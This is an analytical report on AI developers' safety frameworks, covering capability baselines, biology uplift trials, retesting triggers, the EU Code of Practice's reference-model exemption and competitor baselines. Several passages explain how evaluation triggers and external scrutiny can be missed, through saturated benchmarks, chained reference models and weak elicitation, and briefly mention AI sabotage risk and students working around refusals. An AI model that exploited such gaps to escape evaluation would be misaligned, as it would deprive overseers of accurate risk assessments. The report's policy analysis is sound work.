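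In its August 2026 Risk Report, quoted by thezvi, Anthropic describes the doubling as a "potential early warning". Its greatest fear is that effective compute will grow by a factor of between 10³ and 10¹⁰ within a year. How much warning a doubling gives depends on the normal rate. If that rate is 9-fold, a doubling means 81-fold growth, well below the feared range. If it is 35-fold, as in the 2024 policy, a doubling means about 1,000-fold growth, which is already the bottom of the range and so gives no advance warning. Anthropic should publish a figure for the normal rate, because its current policy gives 9-fold only as an illustration and does not commit to one.

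### What Anthropic found in 2026

Anthropic concluded in August that it had not reached the doubling, but said "we are less confident in this assessment" than before, as SiliconANGLE reported. One reason, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), is that its best task-based tests have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to separate them.

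Anthropic's way of measuring the pace could miss some of the change. Its 2024 wording referred to effective compute, which does not depend on a list of tests. The current wording refers to aggregate capabilities, which Anthropic measures partly with an index that combines scores from many tests. A model that improves mainly at AI research may barely raise its score on such an index. This seems to have happened with Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Its lead on the index is only 1.5 points, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress.

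Model 2 stands out more on CoBench, which tests whether models can diagnose problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. It scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. One model's results aren't enough to establish how large the distortion is, but they are a reason to track research ability separately.

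### More work by AI without a doubling

Fortune (2026) reported that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. These figures measure the amount of code, while the threshold concerns how fast AI improves, so even though they seem to conflict with less than a doubling in the pace of AI progress, they don't rule it out.

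AI can take over a large share of a company's research without doubling the speed of that research. Suppose AI instantly does tasks that used to take up a quarter of the working time. The remaining work still takes as long as before, so the research as a whole is only 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.33, times as fast. To double the speed, people would also have to do the remaining work 1.5 times as fast, or AI would have to take over half of the original working time. Even then, the pace of AI progress would not double if the supply of computing grew no faster.

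Handing a quarter of the research to AI would still be a large change in how a company builds AI, but a threshold based only on the pace of progress would miss it. OpenAI's High level might cover it, since a system that did that much could plausibly be as useful as a capable assistant for every researcher. Anthropic itself writes that it may be sensible to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with milder requirements. A threshold for the share of research that AI does would be an obvious candidate, though someone outside the company would need to check how the company measured that share before any safeguard depended on it.

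## The internet-only comparison group in biology trials

When a policy names 2021 or 2023 as its baseline, evaluators have to work out what people could do with older tools. In biology, researchers can measure something close to this directly. They run uplift experiments, in which they randomly assign volunteers to a group that has only the internet or a group that also has an AI model. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model. The baseline is the internet-only group, or control group.

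But a control group without AI still has today's videos, databases and published methods, so it doesn't recreate the conditions of 2021. A trial therefore estimates AI's total contribution today. In the earlier invented example, that contribution was 9 points, a figure none of the dated baselines gave.

### Trials of research and planning

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. Over about three hours, participants answered five research questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Specialists marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

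GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, although it notes that the result for total accuracy would have been significant on its own. With 25 people in each group, the study could detect only very large effects. It also doesn't establish that experts benefit more than students, because the experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some time trying to get around its refusals.

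OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift. It also found that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected, and that attackers were more likely to be limited by a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise, neither of which written answers can measure.

Anthropic later ran several trials in which volunteers had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had eight to ten people, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic calls these "controlled trials", but it may not have assigned people at random.

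*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the uplift in these small trials as notable and counts it among the reasons for the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help its policy was meant to catch. Opus 4 therefore became the first model Anthropic released under the safeguards in its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which aim to prevent catastrophic misuse and theft of the model.

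In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found the decision largely justified, even though it saw no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. The evaluations showed that the danger was plausible but arguably failed to measure the physical obstacles that make sceptics doubt it. Epoch AI thought that answering the sceptics would probably require trials in a real laboratory.

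### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial to date. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

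The volunteers worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure genetic material. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and left them to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

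The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference of one person.

The models seem to have helped more with growing cells. In that task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. That result deserves some caution because Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without correcting for their number, and because dropping people who left early can make randomly assigned groups less alike. People with models also grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and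 they had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the four main tasks.

Assembling DNA went badly. People using the models submitted requests for materials sooner, but they were no quicker to request the correct ones, because the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

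Zhang and colleagues got a very different result with models of about the same generation. They gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computer-based tasks, and those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four question sets that experts had also attempted, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Both trials used internet-only baselines, so the baseline can't explain much of the difference in results. The designs and volunteers also differed, but the most likely explanation is that models help novices far more with answering questions than with laboratory work.

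### How much help the laboratory trial can rule out

Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters, when surveyed, predicted 12% and 27%. The real figures were so low that the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models gave no help. The predicted success rate for people without AI was nearly twice the real one, which shows why it is worth measuring a baseline when possible.

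After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that people with AI models succeed at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as often as people with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and 0.74 means that people with AI models succeed about a quarter less often. If the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1. The AI models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little, but the trial did not establish this. The trial is fairly good evidence against a threefold gain on a typical task.

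The upper limit applies to one task, but a weapons project needs many. If a model made each of five successive tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would be about 5.4 times as likely to succeed (1.4⁵). The trial showed no sign of such compounding. For the three core tasks together, the pooled estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Given the control group's success rate of 6.6%, that interval corresponds to a success rate with the model of about 4.5% to 15.5%, or from 2 percentage points worse to 9 points better.

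Companies have not said whether a 9-point gain would count as significant help under their policies. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive common numerical thresholds for the industry in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, but found the evidence on biology too limited to support one.

Researchers also disagree about how strong the evidence should be before anyone acts on it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05, because false positives set bad precedents in a young field. OpenAI argued in 2024 that missing a real danger could do much more harm than a false alarm. OpenAI's argument is better suited to decisions about safeguards, because a trial that would usually miss a doubling of the odds at the ordinary threshold would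 miss it even more often at the stricter one. A developer should look at the top of the trial's confidence interval and decide whether it could accept a model that helped that much.

### Keeping AI out of the control group

Search engines now show AI-written answers, so a control group with unrestricted internet access becomes a rolling baseline. Three of the trials tried different ways to prevent this.

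| Trial | Rule for the control group | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Disqualification for any use of generative AI, including AI search features | A supervisor in the room watched the experts' screens |
| Zhang and colleagues | No language models; Google searches through the "Web" tab, which omits AI answers | The study's own platform logged model use, but the researchers couldn't rule out use elsewhere |
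| Hong and colleagues | No AI tools, messaging or email; forums could be read but not posted to | Firewalls on the study's devices and network blocked all known AI tools, including AI search answers |

Anthropic describes its control group as having only "basic internet resources", a phrase that leaves open whether AI answers in search results counted.

If people in the control group secretly use AI, a helpful model looks less helpful than it is. Suppose that 10% of people succeed without a model and 30% succeed with one, and that a fifth of the control group secretly uses one. The control group's success rate rises to 14% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30%). The measured uplift then falls from 20 percentage points to 16, and the ratio of the two groups' success rates falls from 3 to about 2.1.

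AI use in the control group probably had little effect on the laboratory trial. Four of the 76 people in that group admitted to using AI, none of them in more than a quarter of sessions, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. The true number may be higher, since using AI was against the rules and some people may not have admitted it. *Principles and Guidelines* also warns that people in the same class or team may share what a model tells them, and suggests assigning whole groups to one condition when that is likely. Hong and colleagues avoided much of this problem by putting their two groups in separate rooms.

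Even a strict firewall that blocks chatbots will let through forum posts and tutorials that people wrote with a chatbot's help. As these pages become more common, the control group will get more indirect help from AI, and researchers have no obvious way to filter it out.

### Volunteers who have already used AI

Researchers can stop volunteers from using AI during a trial, but they can't undo the effects of years of earlier use. By January 2024, about half of the students in OpenAI's trial were using language models every day. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) expects most laboratory trials to recruit college students who already know AI systems well. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites interviews with 16 people who had run uplift trials, which also identified users' changing habits as a problem.

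This familiarity could bias the baseline in either direction. People who rely on chatbots may be worse at searching and reading for themselves than people were in 2021, which would lower the control group's scores and make the uplift look too large. They may also have learned some biology from a chatbot before the trial, which would raise the control group's scores and make the uplift look too small. In the model group, experienced users probably get more out of a model than novices would have in 2021. Evaluators should count that as part of today's risk, since attackers have had the same practice.

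Hong and colleagues gave all their volunteers four hours of training in using language models before dividing them into groups. This made the groups comparable, but the control group then had to work without tools it had learned to use. Over the eight weeks, people in the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it was helping. If the control group had become discouraged, the measured uplift would have been too high, but both groups reported similar effort and frustration.

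Researchers have so far found little evidence that volunteers' earlier experience with AI distorts results. OpenAI found that it had no effect on accuracy, and Hong and colleagues found no clear evidence that it changed how much the models helped with growing cells. Both tests were weak because the samples were small. This will be harder to check in later trials because there will be fewer volunteers with little AI experience for comparison.

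### Models that change during a trial

A trial also fixes the models it tests, and they become outdated much faster than the control group does. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during the laboratory trial, and Hong and colleagues gave the model group access to GPT-5 from 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 from 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Zhang and colleagues also added Claude Opus 4 about halfway through their trial, though only 11% of their participants used it. Adding new models reflects what an attacker would do, but it makes the result an average over a changing set of tools. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends keeping to one version of a model, which makes the result clearer, but that version will soon be obsolete.

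Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their last session, and no laboratory trial of similar size appears to have tested the models of 2026. The modest uplift they found is therefore poor evidence about current models, and a company that cited it to justify weaker safeguards would be relying on an old measurement. The control group's 6.6% should stay useful for longer. Researchers could repeat the same tasks with new models and a new control group to check whether that figure had changed, and so separate the effect of better models from that of better ordinary resources.

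### Agents, specialised tools and experts

In all these trials, a person asked a model for help and then did the work, which limits how much of the model's ability can affect the result. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of people with models never uploaded an image for analysis, although much of the work involved judging things by eye. An agent that planned the work, checked photographs and ordered supplies without waiting to be asked might help such people much more. OpenAI's 2024 trial restricted the model further by giving GPT-4 no tools, not even web browsing.

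Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case or applying it to models with extra tools or laboratory automation. The internet-only baseline doesn't cause this limitation, since researchers could compare the same kind of control group with people who had agents. Because the trial scores completed tasks, it would measure the agents' help whatever form it took.

The trial also excluded AI tools built for biology. Hong and colleagues mention newer ones that make far fewer errors when analysing genetic sequences, which is where the general-purpose models failed in the DNA task. A novice with such a tool might do much better at one of the hardest parts of the work. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial did not test whether AI would help someone obtain them.

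Both of the 2026 trials tested only novices. Experts are better able to notice a model's mistakes and ask useful follow-up questions, so a model that gives a beginner little help could still be valuable to an expert. Anthropic has run planning trials with PhD-level biologists and found that its models helped them, but those trials didn't involve laboratory work. In a company report quoted by WDBO, a Florida radio station, Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the point of meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so it designed their safeguards mostly for novices. It is no longer certain that its current models are well below that point.

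Laboratory trials with experts would need different measures of success. If 60% of experts complete a task without AI, no model can make them more than 1.67 times as likely to succeed, however much work it saves them. Researchers would have to measure the time experts save, or set problems that few of them can solve without AI.

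## An earlier model as the reference: retesting rules and the EU Code of Practice

Companies cannot repeat a laboratory trial as large as Hong and colleagues' for every new model. They therefore assess some models fully and judge others by how much they differ from a reference model, which has already been fully assessed. This saves a lot of work, but a company that underestimates the difference will rely on an old safety finding that doesn't apply to the new model.

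### Fourfold growth or a set interval

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, committed the company to evaluating its models after every fourfold jump in effective compute, even in the middle of training. It also required evaluations every three months to catch gains from better tools and from fine-tuning (further training after the main run). *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post about the 2024 revision, quotes both rules. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for evaluations at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

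Effective compute, which Anthropic also used in its AI research threshold, expresses a model's ability as an amount of computing power. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic defined a K-fold increase as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what the older model would have gained from K times as much training compute. To calculate it, evaluators need to know how scores rise with computing power. Suppose that each doubling of training compute adds 6 points on some test. Then

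K = 2^((new score − old score) ÷ 6)

If the old model scored 40 and the new one scores 52, K is 2², or 4, and Anthropic's trigger fires. DeepMind's sixfold trigger would fire at a score of about 55.5.

Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the first stage of training on very large amounts of data. For later improvements, it used elapsed time to decide when to retest, because it had no way to measure how much fine-tuning, better prompting and agent software added to a model's capabilities.

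The 2023 policy relied on a safety buffer to justify leaving a model untested between these points. Anthropic's tests were supposed to ensure that a model that passed would need at least six times its effective compute to become dangerous. The next test was due after effective compute had grown fourfold, which left a factor of 1.5 for other improvements. But Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. The 2024 policy replaced the buffer with informal forecasts of how far a model might improve before its next full assessment. Anthropic kept the fourfold interval, though it could no longer show that the interval was short enough.

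Anthropic also lengthened the other interval from three months to six, saying the shorter one had forced teams to run frequent evaluations at the expense of thorough ones. Under the new rule, Anthropic first checked quickly whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had comprehensively assessed. A model met this standard if its effective compute had risen fourfold or if six months of later improvements had accumulated. If neither applied, Anthropic required no further testing, though the executive in charge of the policy could still order it. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticizes the company for promising the quick check only "routinely" and argues that a commitment to a full assessment at least every six months would have been better.

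The rule did protect well against gradual growth, because it compared each model with the last one Anthropic had fully assessed, not necessarily the last one it had released. Suppose three models in a row each have 1.8 times the effective compute of the one before. Measured from the original reference, the increases are 1.8-fold, 3.2-fold and 5.8-fold, so the third model gets a full assessment. If each model were compared only with its predecessor, none would.

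### "Significantly more capable"

The policy that took effect in July 2026 does not include a multiple of effective compute. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models. Between reports, it publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily. If Anthropic determines that a model it uses only internally could pose much greater sabotage or automated research risks than any model it has analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

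The policy doesn't define "significantly". The test is therefore more flexible than the fourfold rule, since a gain from any source can count, but outsiders can't check whether Anthropic has applied it correctly. The reference can also move more easily than before. A system card, the document that accompanies a new model, counts as a public analysis, so each release can become the reference for the next. A series of modest gains might therefore never lead to an extra analysis. The regular Risk Reports reduce this problem because they should reflect the accumulated gain within six months.

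Anthropic has also used a fixed reference model. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model "clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". It did so because it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed its AI research threshold, and its assessments had become more subjective than it wanted. The first such report covered Opus 4.6. Because the reference is fixed, a series of small improvements can't avoid the trigger. Nearly every important release will eventually require a report, but that is acceptable because the rule decides only whether to write one.

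Anthropic's 2026 system cards rely heavily on comparisons with earlier models. In May's card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview. In July it wrote that Opus 5 was "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk (the risk from a model acting against its developers' intentions). It also found Claude Sonnet 5.5 no more capable than its most advanced models. Anthropic uses these comparisons to choose safeguards too. Sonnet 5 was less capable at hacking than Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, so Anthropic gave it safeguards similar to theirs rather than those it used for the much more capable Mythos 5.

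Anthropic did evaluate these models rather than simply assume they were safe. But a model that is weaker "overall" can still be stronger in a particular area. If a reference model scores 60 on each of three tests and a new one scores 50, 50 and 75, the new model has the lower average but is 15 points better on one test. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and long professional tasks, which matter for hacking and automated research. An overall comparison with a stronger model isn't enough to show that none of those gains is dangerous.

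Price and speed can also matter. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi thinks it makes sense to infer from Mythos's results that Opus 5 has not crossed certain thresholds, provided somebody has checked whether half the price and somewhat greater speed make a difference. Suppose, for example, that each attempt at an attack has an independent 5% chance of success and an attacker can afford ten attempts. The chance of at least one success is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). At half the price, the attacker can afford 20 attempts, and the chance rises to about 64%, though the model is no more capable.

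### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule

European regulators have written a detailed rule on using reference models. The EU's Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, sets out how developers should manage systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models.

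Before releasing such a model, a developer must identify its systemic risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office. Some duties do not apply if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the full conditions, which the developer must meet separately for each risk, such as hacking or loss of control.

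A reference model can qualify in two ways. The developer may have taken it through the whole assessment process, found the risk acceptable and sent the AI Office a Model Report. Or the model may have been on the market before the chapter came out, even though nobody had assessed it under the Code. In either case, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, and the developer must know enough about it, including its architecture, capabilities and safeguards. Under the Code, a developer is assumed to know enough about its own models. To use another company's model, it needs all the information required for a full assessment, including the model's parameters (the numbers that training produces), which in practice rules out most competitors' models.

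The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks of both general ability and abilities specific to the risk. A negligible margin of error is allowed, and so are minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
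- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, behavioural tendencies or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

The developer must allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. The two models need not share an architecture, but a difference matters if it could affect the risk. Architecture is part of what the developer must know about the reference model.

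The benchmark condition is stricter than Anthropic's overall comparison. A model that scored 50, 50 and 75 on three benchmarks would normally fail if the reference model scored 60 on each, because no score may be higher than the reference model's. But saturated benchmarks can make two models with different capabilities look alike. The Code's requirement to use state-of-the-art benchmarks should exclude such tests, if developers and the AI Office take it seriously.

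### Which duties fall away

The exemptions mostly reduce outside scrutiny.

| Normal duty | When it no longer applies |
|---|---|
| Have independent experts evaluate the model as part of the full assessment | The model is similarly safe for the risk in question |
| Give independent evaluators free access after release | The model is similarly safe for the risk in question |
| Update the Model Report at least every six months, for the company's most capable models | The model is similarly safe for every systemic risk identified |
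| Publish a summary of the Model Report, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The model is similarly safe |

The developer must still run its own evaluations, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. It must also send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies its use of the exemption, and update the report if something important changes.

Removing these duties is questionable. A close match on known benchmarks is a good reason not to rerun those benchmarks, but a much weaker reason to keep out external evaluators, who are the people most likely to look for abilities that the developer's tests don't cover. The third condition also refers to known differences, so it can't exclude a model with a new ability that nobody has noticed. On the other hand, qualified evaluators are scarce, and testing a slightly cheaper copy of an old model takes time they could spend on a new one.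 In a statement on the Future of Life Institute page, the people who led the drafting said they had assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the AI Act's computing threshold within a few years. If that happens, some way of sorting models will be unavoidable.

A better compromise would be to let external evaluators spend a few days on open-ended testing of every exempted model, without repeating the full assessment.

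### How long a reference lasts

A model can no longer serve as a reference if it stops meeting the conditions, for example because an incident gives reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable. A developer relying on it then has six months to find another suitable reference or fulfil all the duties it had been exempted from. A company might replace the exempted model before that deadline. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5 a little over five months after GPT-4.5.

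A model does not lose its status through age alone. The drafters' statement lists OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models that the rules cover, and all three were on the market before the chapter came out. A developer could therefore use its own model from this group as a reference in 2026 or later. The reference's age is a limited concern, because a new model can be no more capable than a model from early 2025. The more serious problem is that the old model may never have been assessed to the standard that the Code now sets.

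The permission to disregard minor gains could also let risk build up over successive models. A developer could use each exempted model as the reference for the next, so that small gains added up without any independent evaluation. The text doesn't clearly prevent this. A reference model released after the chapter must have completed the full assessment process, but an exempted model might count as having done so, because the parts it skipped did not apply to it. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring every comparison to use a model that had no exemptions.

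The Commission's page does not mention the reference-model rule, but it describes a group of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, that is meant to help companies apply the Code consistently. That group would be a natural place to settle such questions. The public may not find out how often companies use the rule, because they send their justification to the AI Office and don't have to publish a summary for an exempted model.

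### Reasoning models as a test of the triggers

OpenAI's o1, introduced in September 2024, exposed a weakness in rules based on computing power. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the approaches that work. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so it does better when it has more time to think. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad at the first attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI rated GPT-4o a low risk for chemical and biological weapons, but rated o1-preview, the first version of o1 it released, a medium risk.

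GPT-5 is a second example. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less computing power to train it than to train GPT-4.5, because the company had put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model. GPT-5 was still more capable, and OpenAI applied its High safeguards for biology to the version that reasons at length. It had not applied those safeguards to GPT-4.5.

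OpenAI assessed all these models under its own framework. Its December 2023 framework called for evaluations after a doubling of effective compute or a major algorithmic breakthrough, and o1 could reasonably count as such a breakthrough. If we assume, for simplicity, that the earlier model in each pair was the last one fully assessed, we can also ask what the other rules would have required.

| Rule | GPT-4o to o1-preview (4 months) | GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 (5 months) |
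|---|---|---|
| Fourfold rise in effective compute, measured in pretraining | probably no full assessment | probably no full assessment |
| Three months of later improvements | full assessment | full assessment |
| Six months of later improvements | no full assessment | no full assessment |
| "Significantly more capable" | extra analysis, on an ordinary reading | extra analysis, on an ordinary reading |
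| EU rule | no exemption | no exemption |

The first row depends on details that OpenAI has not published. If it built o1 on a pretrained model similar to GPT-4o, as seems likely, effective compute measured in pretraining would hardly have changed. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5, so algorithms would have had to become more than four times as efficient in five months for the trigger to be met. At the 2.8-fold annual improvement that Anthropic assumed in 2024, they would have become only about 1.5 times as efficient. DeepMind's sixfold trigger would have been even less likely to be met.

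On a generous reading, Anthropic's 2024 policy might have done better, because it also described the fourfold standard as being "notably more performant on automated tests in risk-relevant domains". An evaluator who applied that description to a finished reasoning model would have seen a large jump. But the accompanying definition referred to improvement from a pretrained model, and for improvements made after pretraining, the policy based retesting only on elapsed time.

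The calendar rule therefore mattered a great deal, and Anthropic had just weakened it by extending the interval from three months to six. The change took effect on 15 October 2024, about a month after OpenAI released o1-preview. In both of these cases, the old interval would have led to a full assessment and the new one would not. Anthropic had a sensible reason for the change, and the head of the policy could have ordered an assessment anyway. But a fixed interval works only if capabilities improve at a fairly steady rate, and reinforcement learning produced several years' worth of progress on some tests within months.

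The EU rule handles both cases well because it compares what the models can do, whatever the source of the improvement. The Code also lets developers trigger lighter tests based on how much computing a model uses while answering, and it treats a material increase in ability from this source as a reason to update the Model Report. A company that lets an unchanged model think for ten times as long may therefore have to reassess it, even though its training compute and name stay the same.

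Reasoning models were a fairly easy test for rules based on scores, because they improved at mathematics, science and programming, which evaluators already had benchmarks for. If a model gained the ability to coordinate many copies of itself but its scores stayed the same, it would still satisfy the benchmark condition. The developer would have to catch the new ability through open-ended testing, or by recognising that it created a new way to cause harm.

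### Old scores and new tools

Two models' scores are comparable only if evaluators used similarly effective elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and training that bring out a model's best performance. Often they haven't, because elicitation improves over time. The score a company has on file from a year ago is lower than the same model would get now.

Suppose an old model scored 30 with simple prompting when it came out, and would score 45 with today's tools. A new model scores 32 with simple prompting and 50 with today's tools.

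If the company compares the new model's 50 with the 30 on file, it finds a gain of 20 points, of which only 5 come from the new model. This error will probably lead to an unnecessary assessment of the new model, and the company may overlook the old one. If the danger threshold is 40, the old model has crossed it since its release. Anthropic's 2024 rule allowed for this by applying the six-month clause to existing models as well as new ones.

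If the company tests the new model with simple prompting, it compares 32 with 30 and concludes the two are about the same. This error is more dangerous under a reference-model rule, because weak testing makes the model look eligible for lighter treatment. A company in a hurry therefore has some incentive to test badly, even if nobody intends to cheat.

Anthropic reported problems of this kind in 2024. Some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before answering, and best-of-N sampling, in which the model makes several attempts and the best one counts. Best-of-N sampling can change a result substantially. In the earlier example about price, where each attempt had a 5% chance of success, an evaluator who allowed only one attempt would record 5% instead of the 64% that 20 attempts give.

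Anthropic said the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. An employee who had worked on the policy was more precise in a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, saying that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. That is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's decisions at the time, but it gets weaker as models approach the thresholds, and it doesn't make the scores suitable for later comparisons. Anthropic also disclosed that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation, which was clearly better than finishing on time with scores that were too low.

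The most direct solution is to test both models at the same time with the same methods. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart did this in 2024, when they compared the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with several models, including its previous version. Even with the same methods, prompts and tools that suit one model may suit another less well, and evaluators usually have much more experience with the older model. A new model that needs a different approach can therefore look weaker than it is.

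The old model may also have changed. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI notes that the comparison figures for earlier models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the figures it published when those models launched. Using the latest versions helps readers compare the products now available, but a company applying a reference-model rule needs to know whether the version it is using for comparison is the one it assessed.

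The Code requires developers to elicit a model's capabilities with state-of-the-art methods, match what likely attackers could achieve, and give the model the tools it is expected to have in use. Developers must run the benchmarks for the similarity test within the same evaluation process, so the new model's scores should reflect what it can do. The reference model's scores may understate its capabilities, particularly if it came out before July 2025 and the scores are from that time. The required safety margin helps, but to choose a sensible one, a developer needs some idea of how much the old model would gain from current tools, and it will usually have to run the old model again to find out.

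## Competitors' models as the baseline

A developer can also compare its model with what other companies have already released. This baseline is the main alternative to a fixed year, and it can change without any action by the developer. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found it stated or implied in at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks then published.

### What a competitor's release can change

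OpenAI and Google DeepMind consider competitors when they choose safeguards, after deciding whether a model is dangerous. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon consider competitors' models when deciding whether a model is dangerous.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers marginal risk in its chapter on safeguards, not the one on measuring capabilities. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company promises to confirm rigorously that the situation has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it came out. The clause probably still applies, because OpenAI was still using the framework's levels in November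 2026, when it rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, as Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

Anthropic's position has changed more. Its 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting government authorities. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. The current policy has no such clause. Instead, Anthropic may cite competitors' models to help justify going ahead when the industry's total risk is high.

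| Company | Version | What the comparison can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | The safeguards a dangerous model needs |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Whether to proceed when industry-wide risk is high |
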